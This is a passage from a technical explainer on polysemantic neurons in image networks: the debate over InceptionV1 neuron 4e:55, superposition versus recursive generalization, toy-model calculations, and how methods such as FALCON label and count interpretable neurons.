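*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ(*p*) × *a*ⱼ(*p*), summed over all positions *p*

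Here *a*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of neuron *i* at position *p*. An entry is high if the two neurons tend to be active in the same places, wherever those are in the picture. The procedure measured the cosine similarity between the tables for every pair of pictures and subtracted the total from the score. This favored pictures that activated 4e:55 strongly but had different combinations of textures and details.

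Olah and colleagues argued that the neuron responds to specific details of cats and cars rather than to some subtle feature they share, because the visualizations showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A synthesised picture contains only what raises the neuron's activation, so they could reasonably treat these details as causes of that activation.

The visualizations show that pictures of cats and pictures of cars can both activate 4e:55, but they don't show that fur or headlights are necessary. If the neuron needed only a certain outline, the reward for making the pictures different would still favour covering that outline with fur in one and shiny metal in another, and the results might look like a cat and a car. The 2017 article also warned that this reward can make unrelated details appear, and gave eyes as an example.

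An explainer by AISafety.info describes a more direct test of whether the neuron represents "sleekness". If it did, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers have run experiments like this on such neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them. This would rule out sleekness, but other shared properties would need separate tests. "Only cats and cars" also doesn't quite match the 2017 article, which had already found responses to foxes.

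### Cammarata's V shape

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected its interpretation of neuron 4e:55 in October 2026. His essay says that the standard examples of polysemantic neurons in vision were errors. A Chinese press report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), quotes him as saying that 4e:55 detects a V shape and doesn't recognise cats or cars at all. The pictures on its positive side include the pointed faces of foxes, the pointed fronts of cars, flames, and jets of water from a fireboat. Those on its negative side show round faces, balls and wheels. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also describes the neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

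Two changes in method led to this reading. One kept feature visualizations closer to real photographs, so that they don't rely on connections that photographs barely use. According to 高, Cammarata's team did this by adjusting the settings that constrain the visualization, so that the picture had to follow the activation paths of real images. The neurons in earlier layers that drive 4e:55 in the visualization should then be roughly the ones that drive it when the network sees a photograph.

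The older pictures reportedly contained traces of whiskers and fur because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs. Feature visualization doesn't use photographs, so this influence would have to come through training, which gave the network many strong detectors for animal details. If so, whiskers may really raise the activation of 4e:55, even if they aren't the main thing it detects.

*Feature Visualization* pointed out in 2017 that pictures made with few restrictions avoid misleading correlations but may have little to do with how the network normally works. Stronger restrictions make the pictures look more like photographs, but they can bring back details that merely accompany what the neuron responds to. A picture that follows the paths of cat photographs, for example, may acquire features of cats for that reason alone. Cammarata's pictures point to an outline shared by different objects,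 which would be less likely if the method were only copying photographs.

The other change was to study negative values as well as positive ones. Researchers can look for the photographs that give the lowest values before ReLU, or run feature visualization in reverse. ReLU removes these values, so 4e:55 doesn't send later layers a signal for "round", but they show what lowers the neuron's weighted sum. If 4e:55 just added a cat detector to a car detector, we wouldn't expect its lowest values to come from round things in particular. A scale that runs from round to pointed explains both the lowest and the highest values. It would also fit the neuron's stronger response to the fronts of cars, since wheels are more visible from the side.

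Still, "V shape" is a loose description. Many photographs contain a V somewhere, so a person who expects one will often find one. The description also has to cover the cat legs from 2020. Two legs can form an upside-down V, so either the neuron responds to Vs that point in different directions or the legs need another explanation.

People have mostly reacted to the essay's larger claims about understanding AI. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models. None of these objections is about V shapes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures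 how many neurons language models need, which is also a separate question.

### The argument, premise by premise

The original case for calling 4e:55 polysemantic runs as follows:

1. The pictures that activate the neuron most strongly look unrelated.
2. They have no shared property that explains the activation.
3. So the neuron has several jobs.

Both sides accept that cats and cars look unrelated, although Cammarata thinks the older visualizations exaggerated the difference by adding fur and whiskers. They disagree about whether the neuron responds to a property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues rejected this explanation because the visualizations were full of specific details. Cammarata proposes a particular shared property and supports it with pictures of other things, such as flames.

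A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated images also may not have several jobs. The "John" neuron shows that unrelated inputs can produce a single, sensible output. Cammarata also suggests that many neurons respond to one thing early in training and later come to respond to related things. Each new thing would then resemble something the neuron already responded to, even if the whole set had nothing in common. Whether such a neuron has one job or several would depend partly on how "job" is defined.

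The photographs that activate 4e:55 usually contain both the object and the outline, so testing the second premise directly would require controlled pictures that show one without the other.

| Picture | Expected activation if the neuron detects V shapes | Expected activation if it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car front with a V-shaped outline | high | high |
| V-shaped object that is neither, or a drawn V | high | low |
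| Cat or car front without a V-shaped outline | low | high |
| Ball or plate | below zero before ReLU | no clear prediction |

The second and third rows are the important ones. Flames and fireboats belong in the second. If a flame activated the neuron nearly as strongly as a cat does, the V shape would explain most of the response, but if it activated the neuron only a tenth as strongly, most of the response would remain unexplained. For the third row, researchers could use a flat-fronted van, or a photograph of a cat edited to have a round outline but keep its eyes, whiskers and fur.

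The neuron might also respond weakly to a plain V or a round cat, and strongly only to a cat with a V-shaped face. The description "V shape" would then be too broad, and "cat or car" would leave out the shape. A fuller description would need both the outline and some of the details inside it.

More detailed tests could follow the work on curve detectors. Olah and colleagues drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and rotated photographs to see when the activation faded. For 4e:55, researchers could widen the angle of a V until it became a straight line, or gradually round off its point. If Cammarata is right, the value before ReLU should fall smoothly as the shape becomes rounder and eventually drop below zero. Turning the V upside down would test whether the cat legs fit this explanation.

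### How common polysemantic neurons are

The available figures mostly count how many neurons people can describe, which isn't the same as how many are monosemantic. A person might well mark a polysemantic neuron as understandable, because "cat faces and car fronts" is a clear description. A person may also be unable to describe a monosemantic neuron because they don't recognise the feature.

Estimates of how many neurons people can understand in convolutional networks vary widely. 高 reports that researchers once thought people could understand only about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata gives 99 to 100 percent for the redesigned version. 高 also reports over 99 percent for the last layer of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. ConvNeXt did somewhat worse than the original InceptionV1 in Zimmermann and colleagues' test, but their participants had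 only a few reference images and could not investigate further.

Cammarata's result is strong evidence that a network's last layers don't have to be unreadable, but further tests are needed to know whether the same is true of the middle layers.

Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 also seem to respond to unrelated features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that sparse autoencoders could divide some of them into more monosemantic parts. This doesn't prove that the parts are unrelated, since a neuron that responds to balls could be divided into one part for golf balls and another for footballs.

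In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues describe vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. They take this comparison from earlier research, and their own experiments cover only transformers. For each layer, they mixed visualizations of neurons with visualizations of directions found by a sparse autoencoder and drew 640 at random. Raters judged whether each visualization was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) without knowing whether it showed a neuron or a direction. Sixteen people from outside the field also took part, and both groups rated the neurons less interpretable than the directions in every layer.

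The experiment compares two kinds of unit and doesn't give a percentage of polysemantic neurons. A low rating could also mean that a feature is hard to recognise. In the middle layers, where ratings were generally lower, Kim and colleagues found directions for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. It took them considerable effort to identify these features, so a rater in a hurry might easily have answered "no".

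Studies also differ in what they count as a neuron. Kim and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block of a transformer reads and adds to. Their "raw neurons" seem to be single entries in that list, rather than hidden units of the MLP layers. Each MLP unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes training somewhat more likely to make the unit meaningful by itself. Residual stream entries have no such function, so their low ratings may be weak evidence about MLP neurons.

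The number of jobs a neuron appears to have can depend on whether its positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata counts them separately, calling each sign a "pole", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. A neuron with V shapes on one side and round things on the other has two poles with one job each, but a count of whole neurons might record two jobs.

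Cammarata warns that the percentage also changes with the threshold for weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the threshold makes it seem to respond to a wider range of things. Weaker activations are hard to ignore in image networks too, since they accounted for most of a neuron's effect in Oikarinen and Weng's ablation test. A neuron can have one clear meaning among the images that activate it most and several among those that activate it less.

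## Why a network might mix features: superposition and its rival

If some neurons respond to unrelated things, training must have combined those things in the same neuron. Since 2020 the usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In October 2026 Cammarata proposed a rival explanation called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one feature and spreads to related ones.

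Which explanation is correct affects how researchers should work. If two features share a neuron because the network has too few neurons, many other pairings might have worked as well. Researchers can then learn little from the mixture in any one neuron, and must separate the features before studying them. If the neuron came to respond to more features step by step, researchers can trace how the mixture developed and study the neuron as it is.

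### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the hypothesis in networks so small that much of the arithmetic can be done by hand. Their data are invented. Each input is a list of numbers *x*, one per feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of neurons, *h*, and then tries to recover it:

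*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, meaning how much that feature adds to each neuron. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to write that feature. Training adjusts *W* and the bias *b* to bring *x*′ as close to *x* as possible.

Take three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can point 120 degrees apart:

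| Feature | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The neurons in this model have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative. If only A is present, at full strength, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5. The ReLU at the output sets both negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly.

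| Features present | Neuron activations | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If two of the three features are present together, each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty picture.

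This arrangement is worthwhile only because of the ReLU. For a network without one, and with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues give the error roughly as

*L* ≈ Σᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference between features whose directions overlap. If the network leaves out C and gives A and B a neuron each, the total penalty is 1. Keeping all three features 120 degrees apart makes the first sum zero, but the second adds (−0.5)² = 0.25 for each of six pairs (A with B, B with A, and so on), or 1.5 in total. A network without ReLU therefore does better by dropping C. With ReLU, negative overlaps add no penalty as long as only one feature is present at a time.

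### Why rare features are cheap to overlap

Suppose that each of the three features appears at full strength in 1 percent of images, independently of the others. A million images would then contain about the following:

| Features present | Number of images | Total squared error with 120-degree directions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 970,299 | 0 |
| one | 29,403 | 0 |
| two | 297 | 148.5 |
| three | 1 | 3 |

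Only 298 images in a million contain a collision, and the total error is about 150. The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and always output C's average value, 0.01. That leaves a total error of 9,900, about 65 times as much.

If each feature appears in a share *p* of images, the average error per image is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ with overlap and *p* − *p*² if C is dropped. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, and overlap gives the smaller error only when features are rarer than that. At *p* = 1/2, overlap produces more than twice the error of dropping C.

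The trained networks behaved much like this. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two neurons to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

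Larger layers have more room for superposition. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The room is still limited because small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, for features of a given rarity, the number a network can recover grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

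### What this does to single neurons

In the model so far, nothing ties a feature to a neuron. Someone could rotate all the directions together and the output would stay the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on each neuron, as in an image network, which encourages features to line up with the neurons. With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, the best solutions depended on how often the features appeared:

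| How often each feature appears | Features represented | Neurons with only one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron takes part in four features. Someone who looked at a single neuron would find four unrelated meanings, but would find only one for each pair.

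Another experiment tested calculation as well as storage by having a network with 40 neurons turn 100 positive or negative numbers into their absolute values. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When features were present at least 30 percent of the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were present 0.1 percent of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many neurons gave a large weight to one feature and small weights to others, so their strongest activations would appear to come from one feature and their weaker ones from several. ResNet-50's snow neuron, which also responds weakly to dog-like animals, fits this pattern.

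Elhage and colleagues also argued that the theory fits InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. In the toy model, rarer features overlap more, and later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears, which appear in fewer places than edges do. The researchers were less sure that the toy model's neat geometry would carry over to real networks.

### Superposition and polysemanticity are different things

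Superposition is about how many features a layer represents, whereas polysemanticity is about what one neuron responds to. Either can occur without the other.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so counting polysemantic neurons doesn't measure superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, cats and cars. A cat adds 0.7 to both neurons, and a car adds 0.7 to the first and −0.7 to the second. The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are as many neurons as features, and the two features' directions are at right angles, so later layers can recover both without interference. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others, in which a network represents features nonlinearly or uses a compositional code that doesn't break down into features.

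Conversely, features can overlap without making any neuron polysemantic. This is easiest to see in parts of a network that have no neurons in the strict sense, such as the residual stream of a transformer. It can also happen among neurons if the overlapping features are similar. Ten curve detectors might represent forty slightly different angles, each as its own mixture of neighbouring detectors. If we count every angle as a feature, the layer has more features than neurons, but a person would still describe each neuron as a curve detector.

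### Neurons that grow

In recursive generalization, as Cammarata describes it, a neuron puts out offshoots as it grows during training, and the offshoots put out more, like the branches of a tree. The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote. 高 retells the new essay's example of a neuron that at first responds only to rapeseed flowers. It spreads to other yellow things because the flowers are yellow, and to balls because the flowers are rounded. Through its link with flower fields, it comes to respond to dogs standing in them, and eventually it responds to broccoli too. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic, although every step was small.

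This is plausible because training can strengthen a neuron's response to an image only if the neuron's output changes when its weights change slightly. After ReLU, that is true only for images that already activate the neuron. A rapeseed neuron probably activates a little for lemons, and if that response reduces the network's errors, training will increase it. If an image of a car leaves the neuron at zero, training on that image won't strengthen the neuron's response to it. However, the weights start out random, so a neuron can begin with weak responses to several unrelated things, and training might strengthen more than one of them.

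The account's weakness is that people can easily invent such histories, because nearly any two objects share a colour, an outline or a setting, and four or five such links can join almost anything. A plausible chain is weak evidence if someone made it up after seeing both ends. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training are much better evidence, because they show whether the yellow things really came before the broccoli. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow during training and says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. A useful control would give people random pairs of features and measure how often they find an equally convincing chain.

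The toy model couldn't have produced this result, even if the result is common in real networks, because its features are separate numbers that resemble one another only when they appear together. In photographs, a lemon and a rapeseed flower share a colour, and a taxi and a van share wheels and windows, so a neuron built from earlier detectors will respond to both objects in each pair unless training prevents it.

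### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata blames the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on its design, which made them "overflow", and on weak tools, which made the neurons look less readable than they were. Engineers have since found changes that help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, producing the version whose last layer is 99 to 100 percent readable, and found it broadly readable at every depth.

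The comparison with the original held constant the two things that superposition depends on most, the number of neurons and the rarity of the features in the photographs. A shortage of neurons therefore can't by itself explain why the original was so hard to read. However, the last layer of the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, and the network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so each category could have its own neuron. The shortage should be worse in a middle layer, which may need detectors for thousands of parts, shapes and textures.

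A defender of superposition could reply that the redesign removed it from a network that used to have it. In toy models, the amount of superposition depends on design and training choices as well as on room and rarity. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated several experiments and found that the boundary between overlap and no overlap differs considerably between activation functions, according to a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tested weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. In a toy model with 1,000 features, changing this setting was a good way to control how many features the network represented.

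This reply creates a problem for the theory, however. Elhage and colleagues expected a network with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse without superposition, because it would represent fewer features. But the changes that made InceptionV1 readable were developed to make networks learn better. If the new version classifies photographs at least as well as the old one, superposition wasn't helping the original much. Cammarata goes further, saying that better models are generally easier to interpret, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no such trend in a test with human participants.

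Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They had come to respond to too wide a range of features, but the features were related. This evidence bears more directly on why the original network looked so mixed than a comparison with a better network does, though choosing and judging these neurons took more interpretation than counting readable ones.

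### Less room, broader neurons

Superposition predicts that a smaller network will fit more features into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the redesigned InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size and found all of them broadly readable. One neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

Whether the small network's car neuron mixes features depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. By that definition, the car neuron combines several features, since a larger network separates them. This would be superposition only if the small network kept some trace of the difference, so that later layers could still tell a taxi from a van. If the neuron responds to all cars alike and the network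 has lost the distinction, there is no superposition.

Cammarata's most extreme test, as 高 reports it, was on layer 3b, which contains the curve detector 3b:379. Cammarata cut the layer from its normal 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no shortcuts that could carry information around the layer, so everything had to pass through those 10 neurons. If networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons when neurons are scarce, a 48-fold reduction should have made this obvious.

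All 10 neurons could be interpreted. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to circles and together replaced a larger set of circle detectors. The neurons were less specific than the detectors they replaced, but each still responded to related features.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically produce arbitrary mixtures. It is a less direct test of superposition than it seems, because the toy model doesn't predict overlap under every shortage. A network can also leave features out or merge features that tend to appear together. When Elhage and colleagues' network had room for only one of two such features, it represented their average and lost the difference. Neighbouring curve angles often activate the same detectors on the same image, so merging them this way would produce roughly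 a merged curve neuron.

Layer 3b also detects some of the most common features in photographs. The detector 3b:379 is active far more often than a detector for one breed of dog would be, and common features overlap least in the toy model. Repeating the experiment in a later layer, where features are rarer, would be a more demanding test.

The 10 neurons may also represent more than their descriptions suggest. Each has a map of activations, so later layers can compute a curve's angle from the positions where the curve neuron is active. Later layers could also use combinations of the 10, which someone examining one neuron at a time would miss. The amount of accuracy the network lost would help show whether it kept the fine distinctions somewhere, since a large loss would suggest that it discarded them.

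### The car and the dogs

The idea of superposition in image networks came partly from a circuit that Olah and colleagues presented in 2020. Neuron 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of the area it covers and car windows in the upper part. It feeds several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, where one might expect another car detector.

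Olah and colleagues argued that this mixing was in some sense deliberate. The network had a neuron for cars alone, so it could already tell cars from dogs. It seemed to spread the car feature over the dog neurons because this freed neurons for more important tasks. This would do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared in the same place, because later layers could separate them again.

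For example, a network might have three dog neurons. A particular dog activates one of them at 1 and leaves the others at 0, while a car activates all three at 0.6. A later neuron can detect the car's combination by adding the three activations and a bias of −1.2. It outputs 0.6 for the car and zero for the dog, since 1 − 1.2 is negative. Without a later neuron like this, the network would store information about the car but never retrieve it.

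Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no part of the network uses the combination. He says his team used automated agents to trace signals through the circuit and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The signal then continues to later neurons for cars and dogs, both of which can use the information that an object faces forward. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, which led feature visualization to keep producing pictures of dogs.

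| | Superposition (2020) | Composition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the shared neurons detect | dogs, plus part of a car signal | symmetrical objects facing the camera |
| Why the car neuron feeds them | to store "car" without a neuron of its own | because car fronts are symmetrical |
| What later neurons do | recover "car" from the combination | use "facing forward" as one clue among several |

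On both readings, the car signal reaches later car neurons, so its arrival there isn't evidence for one over the other. The readings differ on what the signal adds. On the 2026 reading, a bus seen from the front or an owl looking into the camera should activate the shared neurons much more than a dog in profile does. Removing these neurons should therefore impair recognition of cars seen from the front more than cars seen from the side. On the 2020 reading, the view should matter less, because the neurons signal "car" whichever way the car faces.

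The new interpretation deserves more weight than the first because it is based on cutting connections, a test not reported for the first. But the claim that nothing reads that combination is a negative finding, so it depends on how thoroughly the team searched the later layers. Cammarata adds that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires. If that's right, the case for superposition in image networks has lost its only worked example and now relies on indirect evidence, such as the additional curve detectors researchers have found in InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders.

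### Where the predictions differ

| Test | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which features share a neuron? | features that rarely appear together, related or not | features that resemble or accompany one the neuron already had |
| Do the pairings repeat when someone retrains the network? | partly, where the data favour certain pairings | often, if the neuron starts from the same feature |
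| How does a mixture arise during training? | the second feature can appear with no steps in between | the steps in between come first |
| Does a later neuron read the combination? | yes, to recover the separate features | it doesn't need to |

Cammarata describes superposition as a theory of arbitrary mixtures, in which we can learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron. But Elhage and colleagues found that pairings in their toy model weren't random. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions, while features that always appeared together tended to get directions at right angles. They also point out that if pairings were random, researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by looking for pairings that don't repeat across networks. Cats and car fronts, however, might share a neuron in many networks because a photograph rarely shows both in the same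 place.

If two features share a neuron in repeated training runs, that isn't enough to show that they are related. Unrelated partners that change from run to run would count strongly against recursive generalization. When pairings do repeat, researchers could distinguish it from superposition by comparing features that are equally unlikely to appear together but differ in how similar they look. Recursive generalization would explain why a fox shares a neuron with a flame rather than a bathtub, since foxes and flames have a similar colour and pointed shapes, but superposition would not. Researchers would need to measure similarity in advance, for example from the activations of earlier layers, because they could otherwise look for a resemblance after seeing which features were paired.

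Examining later neurons may be the most informative test, because overlapping directions are useful only if something later in the network can separate them. A researcher could look for later neurons whose incoming weights match a proposed combination, then ablate that combination while keeping each neuron's average activation the same. If the network gets worse only at recognizing cars, the combination represents cars.

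Some researchers accept readable neurons without giving up superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably use something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in their MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that every overlap adds small errors, and the interference would be too great if every layer overlapped its features. She restricts the argument to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare room has no need to compress. This compromise could apply to vision transformers, but not to the car and dog circuit, because InceptionV1 has no residual stream. It also suggests that readable neurons in one part of a network are weak evidence about other parts.

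Researchers are having a similar dispute about language models. Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 percent. Using their descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as the directions from sparse autoencoders. Results from inneratom-ai support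 the other side. It measured how many neurons 23 language models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed for each token, a word or piece of a word, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two models that send each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens. These results don't settle the matter for image models, which differ in their data and architecture. Most of the measurements also show how many neurons matter at once or how well people can describe them, not whether a shape or texture in a photograph is spread over several neurons that each respond to something else.

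## Patterns that become clear only when several neurons fire together

One way to look for a pattern spread over several neurons is to find photographs that strongly activate all of them at once, which is called joint activation. This would work in the toy network from Elhage and colleagues in which each feature had its own pair of neurons. In real networks, Kalibhat and colleagues found that photographs that strongly activate two neurons at once are much more alike than those that activate either neuron. Their examples include neuron 188, which is activated by mushrooms and water towers. *NeurFlow* (2025) starts from the broader hypothesis that networks process visual features in groups of neurons.

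### How FALCON labels a neuron

Kalibhat and colleagues call their method FALCON (Automatic Feature Explanation using Contrasting Concepts). They mostly apply it to a network's last layer. FALCON runs the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and scales each image's list of activations so that their squares add up to 1. For neuron *i*, it then keeps every image *j* whose scaled activation *h*ⱼᵢ is above a threshold α:

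*T*ᵢ = { *j* : *h*ⱼᵢ > α }

The threshold is 16 standard deviations above the layer's average scaled activation, so only extreme activations pass. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.

The neuron may respond to a small part of each photograph. FALCON therefore uses Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the areas that raised the activation, and crops each photograph to the strongest area. CLIP compares the crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and selects the five closest matches. FALCON splits these captions into nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives, and drops general words such as "photo" and "background".

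Each remaining word *w* gets a score:

score(*w*) = (1/|*T*ᵢ|) Σ_q max_p *C*(*w*, *q*, *p*)

Here *C*(*w*, *q*, *p*) is CLIP's confidence in caption *p* for image *q* if the caption contains the word *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. The formula takes the highest value for each image and averages these values over the images. Suppose a neuron has four images, and "coat" appears in captions for three of them, with highest confidences of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28. The score for "coat" is 0.90/4, or about 0.23. A word that appears for only one image, with a confidence of 0.36, scores 0.09.

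FALCON keeps every word that scores above 0.08, so both words would pass. With confidences of around 0.3, a word needs to fit only about a quarter of the images. The word list for a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects can therefore contain words for both.

The last step removes words for things that often appear alongside a feature but aren't part of it. FALCON looks for images on which the neuron's activation is below its average but the other neurons' activations are similar to those for the top images. To measure this similarity, it averages the activation vectors of the top images, leaving out neuron *i*, and takes the dot product of that average with each candidate image's vector. If the result is at least 0.7, the candidate counts as a contrasting image, and FALCON discards any word it also finds for that image.

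In a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, neuron 10 responds to komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrasting images showed other white dogs, so "white" and "dog" were removed. The remaining words describe well what sets the neuron apart, although someone who read only "shaggy, coat" might expect it to respond to a brown coat as well.

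### Where "less than 20 percent" comes from

The abstract of Kalibhat and colleagues says that individual neurons can explain less than 20 percent of the representation space. The percentage comes from a counting rule, under which a neuron qualifies if more than ten of the 50,000 images exceed the threshold. Nobody judged the other neurons one by one and found them unreadable. The appendix gives the share for seven versions of ResNet-50, which differ in how they were trained:

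| Training method | Threshold α | Neurons with more than ten strong images |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% |
| SwaV | 0.31 | 6.00% |
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.27 | 0.68% |

Two of the seven are above 20 percent. The supervised network has only about 14 qualifying neurons out of 2,048.

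The rule excludes neurons for rare patterns, however clear those patterns are. If a pattern appears in one image in 10,000, a set of 50,000 contains about five examples, and a neuron that responds strongly to all five and nothing else still fails. A neuron for an entire ImageNet category has about 50 matching images and could pass, but a neuron for something found in only a tenth of those images probably couldn't.

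Rare patterns also make any label hard to check. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a label's measured score can stray from its true score because the probe set is only a sample. For AUC, the margin is

*r* = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) )

where ρ is the share of images that show the concept, *n* is the number of images, and δ is the accepted risk that the error is larger than *r*. The table applies this to 50,000 images with a 5 percent risk. The third column assumes a random sample in which every matching image passes FALCON's threshold.

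| How often the pattern appears | Expected images | Chance of more than ten | Margin of error for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% | 0.19 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 42% | 0.43 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.61 |

A margin of 0.61 guarantees nothing, because it is wider than the gap between the AUC of a random label (0.5) and that of a perfect one (1). The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. In a simulation with a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy settles fastest of the five measures they compared. But accuracy is a poor substitute for AUC, because a label that fits no image counts as correct for every image that leaves the neuron inactive. A better remedy is a larger probe set, such as ImageNet's training set, which should contain about 128 examples of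 a pattern that appears once in 10,000 images.

A later experiment shows how much the counting rule matters. The output layer of an ImageNet classifier has one neuron per category, so researchers know roughly what each neuron should respond to. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) tested two labelling methods on the first 100 output neurons of a supervised ResNet-50. FALCON labelled 11 of them, while the researchers counted their own method as successful for 99. Their method takes a neuron's top 50 images, however high or low the activations are, and keeps the 36 that CLIP rates as most similar. It then prompts the language model GPT-4V to describe what those images have in common.

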